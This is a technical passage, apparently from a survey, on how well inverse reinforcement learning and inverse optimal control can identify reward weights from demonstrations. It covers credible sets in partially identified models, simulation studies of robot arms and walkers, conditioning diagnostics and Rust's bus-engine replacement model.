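The argument depends almost entirely on assuming the Rashomon property, which correlation alone does not guarantee. Caraker and colleagues derive the property for the case where swapping the two features leaves the data-generating process unchanged and the training algorithm is random, with no built-in preference for either feature. They also list three ways to avoid it: uncorrelated features, a deterministic procedure that yields only one model, and an algorithm that favours particular features.

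The second of these applies to the robot. Its likelihood has a single peak, so refitting the same 50 trajectories with a new random seed returns 0.9 and 0.3 again. To apply the theorem, the analyst has to count as "models" the other weight vectors that fit the demonstrations nearly as well. Caraker and colleagues prove a version for this case. If the best-fitting weights on two features are equal and positive, the set of weight vectors whose loss is within any small tolerance of the minimum includes some that weight the first feature more and others that weight the second more.

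The robot's fitted weights are not equal, so the tolerance matters. Moving along the ridge until the weights are equal lowers the log-likelihood by n(1 − ρ)Δ²/4, where n is the number of demonstrations, ρ is the feature correlation and Δ is the gap between the weights. With 50 demonstrations and a gap of 0.6, the reduction is 0.09, which is negligible. With 5,000 it is 9, which is enough to settle the order. Enough data therefore resolves the conflict between the three properties when the true weights differ. If the true weights are equal, the order of the fitted weights will always be due to noise, but with enough data they will be so close that the order hardly matters.

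New demonstrations can also reverse the ranking. If the true gap is 0.6, the fitted gap varies between samples of 50 trajectories with a standard deviation of 1.41, and slowness ranks higher in 34% of samples. Two analysts with separate samples would therefore get opposite rankings about 45% of the time. The 34% comes from the same normal formula that Caraker and colleagues use to predict how often importance scores change order.

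The paper's experiments retrain boosted decision trees, so their rates do not transfer to reward weights, but they show how much the difference between two features' effects matters. At a feature correlation of 0.5, the order flipped in about half of the models when the effects were equal, and never when they differed by 0.2. At a correlation of 0.99, it flipped in 48% of models even when the effects differed by 1. The exact threshold is uncertain because, at a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, one of the paper's tables gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives zero.

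Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over many models, so that interchangeable features tie. They state in their abstract that every method either ranks unstably or reports such ties, but their proof does not cover confidence intervals, probabilistic rankings or set-valued outputs. A credible set is one of these excluded outputs, and it leaves a pair of features unranked only where the evidence for their order is weak. For example, an analyst who requires a posterior probability of at least 95% to rank two features would leave the robot's two features unranked, because the probability of their order is 66%.

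### When the posterior mean is enough

A sceptic could object that a robot needs a policy and not an account of its drivers' motives, and that for choosing a policy the whole posterior is unnecessary. The feature expectations μ(π) of a policy π depend on the environment and the policy, and the weights do not affect them. If the environment is known, the expected reward under the posterior is therefore

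E[w·μ(π)] = E[w]·μ(π)

Two posteriors with the same mean give every policy the same expected reward, in new environments as well as the original one. So a planner that maximises expected reward can replace the posterior with its mean without losing any expected reward.

The argument is correct, but it applies to the posterior mean, not the best-fitting vector. The two are the same when the posterior is normal. When the analyst fixes the length of the weight vector at 1, the robot's posterior has two peaks, and its mean lies between them but is not close to either.

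Suppose the robot can choose between a detour with one unit of clearance, a crawl with one unit of slowness, and a gentler route with half a unit of each. At the fitted weights, their expected rewards are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. The planner takes the detour, and widening the ridge will not change that choice as long as the mean stays the same.

A risk-averse planner would give up 0.3 of expected reward to take the gentler route instead of the detour. The gentler route's reward has a posterior standard deviation of only 0.07, because its features align with the well-determined sum, while the detour's is 0.71. At the fifth percentile of the posterior, the gentler route earns 0.48 and the detour −0.27. Value-at-risk, the loss that is exceeded with only a stated probability, also depends on the spread of the posterior.

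The spread also matters if the robot can learn more before it acts. Suppose it must choose between the detour and the crawl but can first ask a driver which is better. If it learned the difference between the weights exactly, its expected reward would rise from 0.90 to 1.21, so asking is worth up to 0.31. If the same posterior mean came from 5,000 demonstrations, asking would be worth less than a millionth of a unit. A robot that stored only the mean could not distinguish these two cases or use Bayes' rule to update on the driver's answer. Amin and Singh (2016) make a related point about demonstrators who always act optimally in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier methods picked one reward from the set consistent with the behaviour, and observing the same agent in a second environment can rule out that reward. Amin and Singh's algorithm keeps the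 whole set and looks for environments that will shrink it.

Claims about motives are a further exception, because a sign, a ranking or a ratio is not a linear function of the weights. Amin and Singh note that identifying the reward can be the goal, for instance for a psychologist who studies what motivates a mouse. *Bayesian inference in partially identified models* (2016) frames such questions in terms of sets, asking whether every utility function consistent with the data has a certain property, or whether at least one does. Almost every weight vector in the robot's posterior has a positive sum, but slowness is rewarded under some of those vectors and penalized under others.

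Finally, the posterior mean depends on the prior. The refits with different priors showed that an analyst who expects drivers to care about slowness gets a larger posterior mean for slowness than for clearance. To maximise expected reward, the planner then drives slowly past people instead of taking the detour.

### What a credible set does not promise

A 95% credible set contains the true weights with 95% probability if the prior and the model of the demonstrator are right. A 95% confidence set has frequentist coverage, meaning that it contains the true weights in at least 95% of repeated samples, whatever those weights are. With a flat prior and a normal likelihood, the robot's intervals have both properties. With a unit-normal prior on each weight, the 95% credible interval for the difference would contain the true difference in 99% of samples if that difference were 0.6, but in only 42%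 if it were 4.2.

More demonstrations of the same kind would bring both figures towards 95%, but not if the data can never separate the weights. Suppose that slowness always equalled clearance and that the analyst ruled out negative weights. Even unlimited demonstrations would then determine only that the two weights sum to 1.2, so the clearance weight could be anywhere between 0 and 1.2. Econometricians call this range the identified set. The posterior keeps the shape of the prior within this set, as Florens and Simoni (2021) explain in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*.

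The central 95% credible interval for the clearance weight would run from 0.03 to 1.17 with independent uniform priors, and from 0.19 to 1.01 with normal priors of standard deviation 0.3, cut off at zero. If the drivers cared only about clearance, the true weight would be 1.2, and neither interval would contain it however many trajectories the analyst collected.

Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, prove the general result that, in large samples, highest-posterior-density credible sets leave out parts of the estimated identified set, whereas frequentist confidence sets extend beyond its edges. A Bayesian can reply that a 95% credible interval is meant to contain the true weight 95% of the time only on average over weights drawn from the prior, and that it does so. This reply is convincing if the prior reflects a real belief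 about how drivers divide their concern between the two features, but weak if the analyst chose the prior for convenience. Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting an estimate of the identified set, and information about the prior within it, alongside the credible set.

Another remedy is to infer the identified set itself. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) shows that a credible set for it can have correct coverage in large samples without a prior on where the parameter lies inside the identified set. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) gives a procedure for dynamic discrete choice, a close relative of inverse reinforcement learning used in economics. The analyst forms a credible set for the choice probabilities, then collects every parameter value compatible with at least one member of it. For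 the robot with identical features and 50 demonstrations, applying the same steps to the sum would give a range of 0 to 1.48 for the clearance weight.

#### Reporting a range over priors

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, keep the Bayesian framework but drop the single prior. They split the prior into a part that the data can revise (here, the prior on the sum of the two weights) and a part that the data cannot (here, the prior on how the sum divides between them). The analyst specifies only the first part and allows every version of the second, so Bayes' rule gives a class of posteriors.

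Giacomini and Kitagawa show that, for a single weight, the smallest posterior mean in the class is the average lower end of the identified set, and the largest is the average upper end. In the identical-features example, the posterior means for the clearance weight run from 0 to 1.2. A robust 95% credible region contains the entire identified set with at least 95% posterior probability, and the smallest such interval here is 0 to 1.43. In large samples, such a region has the correct frequentist coverage for the identified set if that set is convex.

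For any claim, the method also gives the lowest and highest probability across the class. The probability that the clearance weight is below 1.5 is at least 98%, whatever the prior on the split. The probability that clearance has the larger weight could be anything from 0 to 1, because the demonstrations contain no evidence about it.

Giacomini and Kitagawa measure how much the prior on the split narrows an ordinary credible interval by subtracting from 1 the ratio of the interval's width to the robust region's width. With the normal priors cut off at zero and the same posterior for the sum, the ordinary interval is about 0.17 to 1.03, so the prior on the split makes it 40% narrower than the robust region.

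This method offers no protection against the choice of prior when the correlation is 0.98 instead of 1. Both weights are then weakly identified, so the data can revise the whole prior and the class of priors shrinks to one. Giacomini and Kitagawa accept a single prior on identified quantities because its influence disappears in large samples, but that justification is weak with 50 demonstrations, when a unit-normal prior supplies half of the precision along the ridge.

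An older approach, which they trace to Chamberlain and Leamer in 1976, varies the prior on identified parameters as well. Take any normal prior centred at zero, with precision matrix Λ₀. The posterior mean w̄ satisfies (I + Λ₀)w̄ = Iŵ, where I is the information matrix. Multiplying by w̄ᵀ and rearranging gives

w̄ᵀ I (w̄ − ŵ) = −w̄ᵀ Λ₀ w̄ ≤ 0

This confines the posterior mean to an ellipse with zero and ŵ at opposite ends. For the robot, the posterior mean of the clearance weight can range from −2.55 to 3.45, while the posterior mean of the two weights' sum stays between 0 and 1.2. The extreme values arise only under priors that strongly correlate the two weights. With independent priors, the range for clearance narrows to between 0 and 1.19.

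Allowing every prior can discard knowledge the analyst has. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, argue that a single prior and complete ambiguity can both misrepresent what a researcher knows, and they propose sets of priors between these extremes. For the robot, such a set might contain unit-normal priors whose means lie on the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The posterior mean weight on clearance would then lie between 0.50 and 1.00 rather than between −2.55 and 3.45.

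## Simulation studies with known reward weights

Nobody can check the delivery robot's fitted weights against the truth, because the drivers' real priorities are unobservable. In a simulation, the researcher picks the weights, generates demonstrations from them and measures the error in the estimates. Most experiments of this kind come from control engineering, where inverse reinforcement learning is called inverse optimal control. Control engineers minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, so a positive weight in their work means that the demonstrator avoids that feature. They also usually assume that the demonstrator follows an exactly optimal trajectory and that the only noise comes from the sensors.

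These studies can measure two errors. The weight error is the distance between the estimated and true weights, and the behaviour error is the difference between the trajectories that the two sets of weights produce. A diagnostic may predict only one of these errors.

### The recovery matrix

On an exactly optimal trajectory, a tiny change to any control input leaves the total cost unchanged to first order. Each control input at each step therefore supplies one linear equation in the weights. The equations also involve costs that arise after the observed part of the trajectory ends. Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, represent these with a costate, a vector that measures how much the future cost would rise if each state variable changed slightly. For a window of l steps starting at time t, they eliminate every costate except the one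 just after the window, which leaves

H(t, l) [ω; λ] = 0

Here ω contains the r feature weights, and λ contains the remaining costate, which has one entry for each of the n state variables. The recovery matrix H has ml rows, where m is the number of control inputs, and r + n columns. The analyst computes H from the observed states and controls, the known dynamics and the derivatives of the features.

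If the candidate features include all the relevant ones, the true weights solve this equation, so the rank of H is at most r + n − 1. When the rank reaches that value, all solutions are multiples of one another, and any nonzero solution gives the true weights up to scale, with zeros for the irrelevant features. If a second set of weights that isn't a multiple of the true weights also makes the trajectory optimal, the rank stays below r + n − 1 however long the window is. If a relevant feature is missing, the rank will probably reach r + n, in which case no nonzero weights solve the equation.

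With noisy data, nearly every matrix with enough rows has full rank, so Jin and colleagues replace the rank with a rank index:

κ = σ₂ / σ₁

where σ₁ is the smallest singular value of H and σ₂ the second smallest. Unlike a condition number, this index should be large. The direction belonging to σ₁ is the estimate itself, and σ₁ would be zero without noise. The direction belonging to σ₂ is the closest competitor. Jin and colleagues accept the weights once κ exceeds a threshold and the window is longer than (r + n)/m steps. The second condition is necessary because a matrix with fewer rows than columns always has an exact solution, which would make the index infinite even for very noisy data.

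A short calculation shows how the index relates to the error. Let v be the true solution scaled to length 1, and let E be the part of H that comes from noise. Without noise Hv would be zero, so Hv = Ev. If θ is the angle between v and the direction belonging to σ₁, then ‖Hv‖ ≥ σ₂ sin θ, and therefore

sin θ ≤ ‖Ev‖ / σ₂

The analyst does not know ‖Ev‖, only σ₁, which is never larger than ‖Ev‖. So 1/κ is a rough and somewhat optimistic estimate of the possible error, about 0.01 when κ is 100.

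#### The two-link arm

Jin and colleagues first compare their method with older ones that ignore costs after the observation window. The test system has two state variables and one control, and the data are 100 noiseless steps. The true weights are 0.507 and 0.845 on the squared states and 0.169 on the squared control. The recovery matrix gives the right weights after about 20 steps from any starting point. The older methods need 25 steps if the window starts at step 1 and 60 if it starts at step 3. From later starting points, their estimates settle at 0.018, −0.382 and 0.924 until the window reaches the end of the trajectory. This vector is nearly at right angles to the true one and has the wrong sign for the second state. The system comes almost to rest within 10 steps, so the later steps contain little information.

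The main experiment simulates an arm with two links, each 1 metre long and weighing 1 kilogram, which moves between two poses in one second. The features are the squared torques at the two joints, with true weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The data are one trajectory of 2,000 steps with added Gaussian noise. The algorithm extends the window until κ reaches 100. Jin and colleagues repeat this from nearly every starting point, then add the third and fourth powers of the torques as irrelevant candidate features.

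| Candidate features | Noise (standard deviation) | Average window, in steps | Average weight error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00001 | 65 | 0.0018 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 101 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 289 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 129 | 0.0017 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 244 | 0.0022 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 290 | 0.0026 |
| 6 | 0.0001 | 414 | 0.0032 |

The weight error is the distance between the true weights and the best rescaling of the estimated weights, divided by the length of the true weight vector. For small errors, this equals the sine of the angle between the true and estimated vectors, so an error of 0.0017 means an angle of about a tenth of a degree.

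The table shows that a rank condition is a poor guide to how much data an analyst needs. Based on the number of equations, three steps could be enough for two features and five for six. In the simulation, the algorithm needed about 100 steps for two features and over 400 for six, at the same noise level. Powers of the same torque tend to rise and fall together, so each added feature makes the true weights harder to tell apart from the alternatives.

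The rank index predicted the weight error fairly well. Holding it at about 100 kept the error between 0.001 and 0.0032 while the noise grew a hundredfold and the number of features tripled. The prediction is not exact, since errors at the same index differed by a factor of three. In a further test, raising the threshold improved accuracy up to about 100 and made little difference after that. Jin and colleagues did not compute the arm's motion under the recovered weights, so the index cannot be compared with behaviour error.

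### Similar trajectories from different weights

Inverse KKT methods, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker optimality conditions, look for the weights under which the observed trajectory violates those conditions least. They are fast because they never solve the control problem. The slower bilevel approach computes the optimal trajectory for each candidate set of weights and compares it with the observed one.

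A simulation study by Colombel, Daney and Charpillet (2022), *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control*, raised doubts about the fast methods. As Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024) describe it in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, the study simulated a planar arm with two joints and found that noise of only 0.1° led to large errors in both the weights and the trajectories. The natural diagnostic for these methods is the residual, the amount by which the best weights still violate the conditions. Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, cite the same study for the point that what counts as a good residual varies widely between problems, and even within one problem, depending on the conditioning. A small residual therefore does not reliably predict either error.

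This seems to conflict with the accurate results for the two-link arm, where the highest noise level was 0.001, or about 0.06° for an angle in radians. Differences in features and sampling make a direct comparison difficult. But Jin and colleagues let the algorithm collect data until the rank index was high enough, which protects against the cases where the residual is misleading.

Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet propose a compromise that searches for the weights and an exactly optimal trajectory at the same time, minimising the distance from that trajectory to the data. They tested it on a two-joint arm that reaches for a target in 1.2 seconds, using one demonstration of 120 samples. The cost function has five features: joint velocity, joint torque, hand velocity, joint jerk and change in torque. They varied the noise separately for each joint, from 0.1° to 10°. The method took 0.55 seconds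 on average, compared with 8.2 seconds for the bilevel method.

The trajectory error grew in proportion to the noise, but the weight error was large at only a few noise levels. At some of those levels, the recovered trajectory still matched the true one well. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet attribute this to correlated features such as joint velocity and jerk. Changing the weights on these features barely changed the optimal motion but let the model fit the noise slightly better.

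The mathematics of the ridge explains both patterns. Let G be the matrix of derivatives of the optimal trajectory with respect to the weights, with the overall scale fixed. If the sensor noise has standard deviation σ, the information matrix near the best fit is approximately

I(w) = GᵀG / σ²

Under a flat prior, the posterior standard deviation along a unit eigenvector v is σ/‖Gv‖. As with the delivery robot, moving the weights by one posterior standard deviation changes the predictions by the same amount in every direction, here σ. The behaviour error is therefore proportional to the noise whether or not there is a ridge, while the weight error also depends on ‖Gv‖ and is large in a weak direction, where ‖Gv‖ is tiny.

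The study did not compute G or any other measure of conditioning, so it cannot show whether a diagnostic would have detected the bad cases. Its algorithm already calculates the derivatives needed for G, so computing it would have taken little extra work. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet suggest using more than one demonstration to prevent the overfitting. Repeating the same reach would only average out the noise, whereas a different starting pose or target would also change G and might separate the features.

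#### A walking robot

Rebula, Schaal and colleagues (2021) changed one assumption at a time in *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking*. They simulated a planar walker with a torso, two thighs and two shanks. Its cost function has terms for hip torque, knee torque and the rate of change of torque. They generated one optimal step with equal weights and three more, each with extra weight on a different term.

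The algorithm looks for weights under which the demonstrated step has a lower cost than a set of alternative steps. It then computes the best step for those weights, adds it to the alternatives and repeats the process up to 25 times. Finally, it returns the weights whose best step came closest to the demonstration.

Rebula and colleagues recovered the weights with an average error below 1% when the model was right and the data were clean. They then tried sensor noise of 5%, legs that were 10% too heavy in the model, a walking speed that was 10% too high, and three irrelevant features (torso angle, step length and foot height).

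Of the four imperfect conditions, these irrelevant features caused the largest weight error, but their trajectory error was about ten times smaller than with noise, the wrong mass or the wrong speed. Noise caused the largest trajectory error and the smallest weight error. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the trajectory error under noise, because the recovered step is smooth and cannot reproduce a noisy recording. Even so, no single number could have predicted how the conditions ranked on both errors, and Rebula and colleagues did not compute a measure of conditioning.

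The large weight error came mainly from the demonstration with equal weights. During the search, the algorithm evaluated weights close to the true ones but rejected them because another set, with substantial weight on irrelevant features, matched the demonstrated step slightly better. When some features are near-substitutes for others, choosing weights by how well they reproduce behaviour can make the weights less accurate.

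#### Testing the features instead of the weights

An analyst may also want to know whether any weights could explain the data. Bečanović, Miller and colleagues measure the distance from the observed trajectory to the nearest trajectory that is optimal under some nonnegative weights adding up to 1. If the distance is large, the features are wrong or incomplete.

Their examples are small and use points in two or three dimensions in place of trajectories. In the two-dimensional example, five quadratic features generate the set, and the data are 100 noisy copies of a point outside it. The average distance to the set is 4.09. Finding the exact distance is usually impractical for larger problems, so they also derive a lower bound that is efficient to compute, which averages 3.78 here. An inverse KKT method produced weights whose optimal points were 6.98 from the data on average, 71% further than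 necessary.

This diagnostic concerns behaviour error, because the distance limits how well any weights can reproduce the data. It cannot detect weak identification. In the plane, a point is optimal if the weights satisfy two linear equations, and the weights must also sum to 1. With five weights, these three equations typically leave a two-dimensional family of solutions for a point inside the set, so the distance can be zero while most of the weights remain undetermined. Adding a feature can never increase the distance, because its weight could be zero, but it adds another weight to identify. An analyst who chose features by this test alone would tend to include too many.

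### Unique weights that are hard to recover

Linear-quadratic control separates the two kinds of error especially clearly. The state evolves as x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t, and the agent minimises the sum of xᵀQx + uᵀRu over a fixed number of steps. The cost is linear in the entries of Q, which act as weights on products of state variables. The best control at each step is u_t = K_t x_t, where the matrix K_t is called the gain, so the gains fully describe the behaviour.

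Zhang and Ringh (2021), in *Inverse linear-quadratic discrete-time finite-horizon optimal control for indistinguishable homogeneous agents*, recover Q for a group of identical agents, such as birds in a flock, when the observer cannot track individual agents over time. Their method needs only the sum of xxᵀ over all the agents at each time, which does not depend on the order of the agents. They fix R as the identity matrix to remove the ambiguity of scale. They prove that Q is unique if the number of time points exceeds the number of state variables, and that it is the only solution of a convex optimisation problem.

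Their first simulation used 500 random systems with three state variables and one control. Each data set contained noiseless observations of 15 agents at 20 time points. Some estimates of Q were far from the truth despite the uniqueness proof. The objective was so flat around the solution that the difference between its values at the estimated and true weights was several orders of magnitude smaller than the values themselves. Limited numerical precision therefore caused the solver to stop at the wrong Q. The gains were generally more accurate than Q, and the matrices A + BK_t, which predict the agents' movements, were more accurate still.

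Zhang and Ringh trace the problem to the controllability matrix, which contains B, AB, A²B and so on, and shows how strongly the controls can move each combination of state variables. If the controls can hardly move some combination, the penalty on it can hardly affect the choice of control. The matrix's condition number ranged from 290 to 744,000 across the random systems.

A one-step example illustrates the mechanism. Suppose one control u affects two quantities, which become 1 + u and 1 + 0.01u, and the cost is

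(1 + u)² + q(1 + 0.01u)² + u²

The best control is −0.505 if q = 1 and −0.525 if q = 5. If the true weight is 1, an analyst who estimates it as 5 predicts a control that is wrong by only 4%, and using that control raises the cost by 0.05%. The increase is this small because the actuator is weak. If a stronger actuator changes the second quantity to 1 + u, the best control becomes −0.667 for q = 1 and −0.857 for q = 5, and the same mistake raises the cost by 16%.

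The condition number plausibly explains the weight errors in the 500 systems, and the same argument also explains why the behaviour errors were smaller. But Zhang and Ringh report only the range of condition numbers and do not relate them to the errors system by system, so the simulation does not establish that the worst-conditioned systems had the worst estimates.

A second simulation used a point moving in a plane, for which the measure of controllability has a condition number of 1, and added sensor noise. The average weight error fell roughly in proportion to M^(−0.53), where M is the number of agents, which is close to the usual rate for statistical estimates. Four times as many agents therefore about halved the error. The error fell steadily despite the noise, whereas badly conditioned systems could leave large errors even with perfect data. The two experiments also differ in dimension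 and in the number of agents, so conditioning may not explain the whole difference.

### Separate indices for behaviour and weights

Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics*, study a harder version in which the observer does not know A or B either. They work in continuous time and recover the unknowns in stages, with a separate measure of conditioning for each stage:

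- c_X measures how fully the observed states cover all directions. It governs the recovery of the gain K(t).
- c_AB measures how much K(t) changes over time in its least variable direction. It governs the separation of A from B.
- c_QRH measures how much the least noticeable change in Q and R, scaled to size 1, would violate the optimality condition. It governs the recovery of the weights.

They prove that when the gain and the closed-loop dynamics are known, A and B are unique if and only if c_AB is positive. To identify the weights, they also fix the overall scale and assume the penalty on the final state is a known multiple of Q. Under these conditions, Q and R are unique if c_QRH is positive. If Q is positive definite, so that every nonzero state is penalized, this condition is also necessary.

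The assumption about the final state excludes a familiar ambiguity. If the system has fewer controls than state variables, there is a nonzero symmetric matrix S with SB = 0. Adding AᵀS + SA to Q and subtracting S from the final penalty then changes the total cost only by −x₀ᵀSx₀, where x₀ is the starting state. This is the linear-quadratic form of potential shaping, and the original and altered weights cannot be told apart from any trajectory.

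For the last stage, Yu and colleagues prove the bound

weight error ≤ 2ε / (c_QRH − δ)

where ε is the amount by which the true weights violate the estimated optimality conditions, and δ is the error in the matrix that represents those conditions. The index in this formula is the version computed at the sampling times. Suppose ε and δ are both 0.01. With an index of 1, the weight error is at most 0.02. With an index of 0.02, it could be as large as 2, and if the index is 0.01 or less the theorem gives no bound. The index depends on the units of the state variables, so its value means little until the analyst compares it with δ.

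The bound on the error in the gain depends on c_X but not on c_QRH, so an observer whose data have a large c_X and a small c_QRH can learn the behaviour accurately but the weights poorly. Zhang and Ringh saw much the same combination in the 500 random systems. An upper bound does not predict the actual error, however, which may be far smaller. Yu and colleagues report that their numerical experiments support the theory and illustrate the diagnostic value of the indices. They advise treating a small index as a shortage of information in the data, not as a software fault. If c_AB is small, they suggest concentrating on a period when the gain varies more, or combining trajectories with different horizons or final penalties.

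### What a simulated demonstrator leaves out

In most of these simulations, the demonstrator follows the same model that the analyst fits. Jin and colleagues, for example, generate the arm's motion with the same dynamics and squared torques that they later give to the algorithm, along with some irrelevant features. A diagnostic that works under these conditions measures how well the data could determine the weights if the model were right. Such simulations do not test it against errors in the model that move estimates along a ridge without widening the posterior.

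Rebula and colleagues come closest to testing such errors, with encouraging results. Their algorithm still identified the term with the most weight when it was given the wrong leg mass or speed. But their three original features may be unusually easy to separate. Penalising hip torque more heavily reduced the hip-torque term from 0.098 to 0.036 and raised the knee-torque term from 0.081 to 0.204. Because different weights led to clearly different gaits, there was no wide range of weights that fit almost equally well, over which a modest modelling error could shift the estimate. They did not combine a wrong model with the irrelevant features, the case where theory predicts the largest errors in the estimated weights.

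They also point out that a missing constraint can look like a preference. If a walker lifts its feet high to clear an obstacle that the model omits, the algorithm may infer that the walker likes to lift its feet. Real demonstrators may also have no single set of true weights, because, as Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet note, a person's cost function may vary over time and from one repetition to the next. Measurements of people are also less accurate than most of the simulated ones. According to Bečanović, Miller and colleagues, measured hip angles can be off by several degrees during walking, which is dozens of times the highest noise level in the two-link experiment.

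With real people, an analyst can observe only the behaviour error, which the simulations show can be small even when the weights are badly wrong. A more demanding test is to use the weights to predict behaviour in a situation where it should change. The arm and walking studies compare trajectories only on the motion that supplied the demonstration, although Villin and colleagues evaluated rewards under new dynamics in their maze and random-environment experiments. For people, Rebula and colleagues propose inferring a cost function from someone's level walking, using it to predict how that person climbs stairs, and comparing the prediction with a recording.

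## How the diagnostics are used in published applications

When the demonstrator is a real person, nobody knows the true weights, so readers depend on what the analyst chooses to report about identification. García-García and colleagues examined such reporting in 120 applications of ridge-type estimators to generalized linear models. These estimators, which are distinct from a ridge in the posterior, shrink coefficients towards zero much as a normal prior does. Analysts use them because they think their predictors are collinear, so they ought to be more careful than most to show that collinearity in their papers.

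### What 120 applications reported

In August 2026, García-García and colleagues searched the Web of Science for papers that cite at least one of three early works on the subject: Mackinnon and Puterman's, Weissfeld and Sereika's, and a 1992 paper by Segerstedt on ridge estimation. They found 226 records, or 179 after removing duplicates, and kept the 120 that applied a ridge-type estimator to real data.

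| Evidence of collinearity in the paper | Papers |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Only pairwise correlations or variance inflation factors | 11 |
| A diagnostic computed from the unweighted features | 5 |
| A diagnostic computed from an unstated matrix | 36 |
| A diagnostic computed from the information matrix | 60 |

More than half of the last 60 papers do not say whether they rescaled the features, although rescaling can greatly change a condition number. Of the 100 papers that gave a condition index, a condition number or an eigenvalue diagnostic, 61 stated no cutoff. Among the others, 15 used a cutoff of 30, seven used 10, six used 100 and one used 1,000. One paper used 30 for its first data set and 10 for its second without explaining the change. García-García and colleagues count a missing diagnostic as unreported because the analyst may have computed one and left it out.

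They also recomputed the condition numbers for five data sets that many of these papers use. The last two columns of the table below use the Weissfeld–Sereika scaling.

| Data set | Published condition numbers | Recomputed, with intercept | Recomputed, without intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer remission | 17 to 130,000 | 315 | 32 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 214 to 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 78 | 14 |
| Mine fractures | 2,093 to 2,140 | 28.6 | 7.4 |
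| Body fat | 3,394 to 4,026 | 352 | 334 |
| Plastic plywood | 75 to 296,000 | 877 | 323 |

Some of the spread is legitimate, because the papers fitted different models and sometimes different sets of predictors, but much of it is not. García-García and colleagues could reproduce published values for only three of the five data sets. The figure of 214 for nitrogen dioxide comes from a 2016 paper, and five later papers repeated it without recalculating it, two of them for a model with different weights. The figure of 1.6 × 10¹⁶ is an artefact of centring the columns. In that model, one weighted sum of the columns is exactly constant, so centring turns it into zero and makes the matrix singular.

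With an intercept, four of the five recomputed values are still above 30. The original papers were therefore mostly right that their data were collinear, even where the number they reported was meaningless.

The review is relevant to reward learning because softmax choices are linked to logistic regression, so analysts can make the same mistakes in both. But its percentages don't measure how often reward-learning papers make these mistakes. García-García and colleagues selected papers because they cited work on ridge estimation, and the data sets they recomputed cover subjects such as tumours and plywood, not sequences of decisions.

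None of the 120 papers explicitly checked for collinearity between the intercept and a predictor, and in 24 of them the calculation could not have detected it. This matters for reward learning because a reward can contain an intercept if it gives a single action a fixed penalty, even though a softmax over actions does not include one automatically.

### The bus-engine costs

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher either kept a bus's engine or replaced it. From ten years of records on 104 buses, Rust estimated the cost of a replacement, R, and the rate c at which monthly operating costs rise with mileage. Operating costs include the loss of passengers' goodwill when a bus breaks down. If x is the mileage since the last replacement, in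 units of 5,000 miles, the immediate reward is −0.001cx for keeping the engine and −R for replacing it. The reward weights are therefore −c and −R.

| Buses | Bus-months | Replacements | R (standard error) | c (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups 1–3 | 3,864 | 27 | 11.73 (2.60) | 4.83 (1.79) |
| Group 4 | 4,292 | 33 | 10.08 (1.58) | 2.29 (0.64) |
| All four groups | 8,156 | 60 | 9.76 (1.23) | 2.63 (0.62) |

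These estimates assume a monthly discount factor of 0.9999. Rust's tables do not include the correlation between the two cost estimates. It should be positive, because a higher replacement cost delays replacement and a steeper operating cost brings it forward, so raising both barely changes the usual timing.

For one version of the model, the published figures are enough to work the correlation out. Rust also fitted a short-sighted Zurcher with a discount factor of zero, who compares only the current month's costs. The log-odds of replacement are then 0.001cx − R, which is a logistic regression on mileage with −R as its intercept. For group 4, R is 7.64 with a standard error of 0.72, and c is 71.5 with a standard error of 13.8. If c were known, the precision of R would be the sum of p(1 − p) over all bus-months, where p is the fitted probability of replacement. The fitted probabilities add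 up to the 33 observed replacements and are nearly all small, so the sum is about 32. The variance inflation factor is then

32 × 0.72² ≈ 17

and the correlation is √(1 − 1/17), or about 0.97. With the intercept included, the scaled condition number is only about 8. An analyst who removed the intercept before computing the diagnostics would have a single feature left and would find no collinearity at all.

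The missing correlation changes how precise the results look. In the short-sighted model, keeping and replacing an engine are equally attractive at a mileage of R/(0.001c), or about 534,000 miles. A reader who assumed the two estimates were independent would calculate a standard error of about 115,000 miles for this figure, but with the correlation of 0.97 it is about 55,000. The ridge here makes the ratio of the weights better determined than the separate standard errors suggest, whereas the delivery robot's ridge made it less well determined.

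#### Rare replacements

Zurcher replaced an engine in only 0.8% of the bus-months in group 4. Near-certain choices provide little information, so the 4,292 decisions provide about as much evidence on R as 128 decisions in which replacing and keeping the engine were equally likely. In the short-sighted model, that much evidence would give R a standard error of 0.18 if c were known, but not knowing c raises it to 0.72.

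Fewer replacements would make this worse. Groups 1 and 2 had none, so fitting a model to them alone could give only a lower limit on R. Every increase in R would make the absence of replacements slightly more probable. The fit to the observed behaviour would still look excellent.

#### The discount factor

The standard errors also treat the discount factor as known. Rust could not estimate it precisely, because lowering it delays replacement just as raising the replacement cost R does. The information matrix was nearly singular when the discount factor was a free parameter. Rust reports that changing the factor to 0.98 barely changed the likelihood or the two cost estimates.

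Refits in EconIRL's *Replications* support the claim about the likelihood but not the one about the costs. The package matches Rust's published estimates and standard errors for group 4 to about four significant figures. The first two rows below are results from its documentation for a slightly different binning of the same records. The third row is Rust's short-sighted fit. Each log-likelihood is relative to that of the fit with a discount factor of 0.9999 and the same binning.

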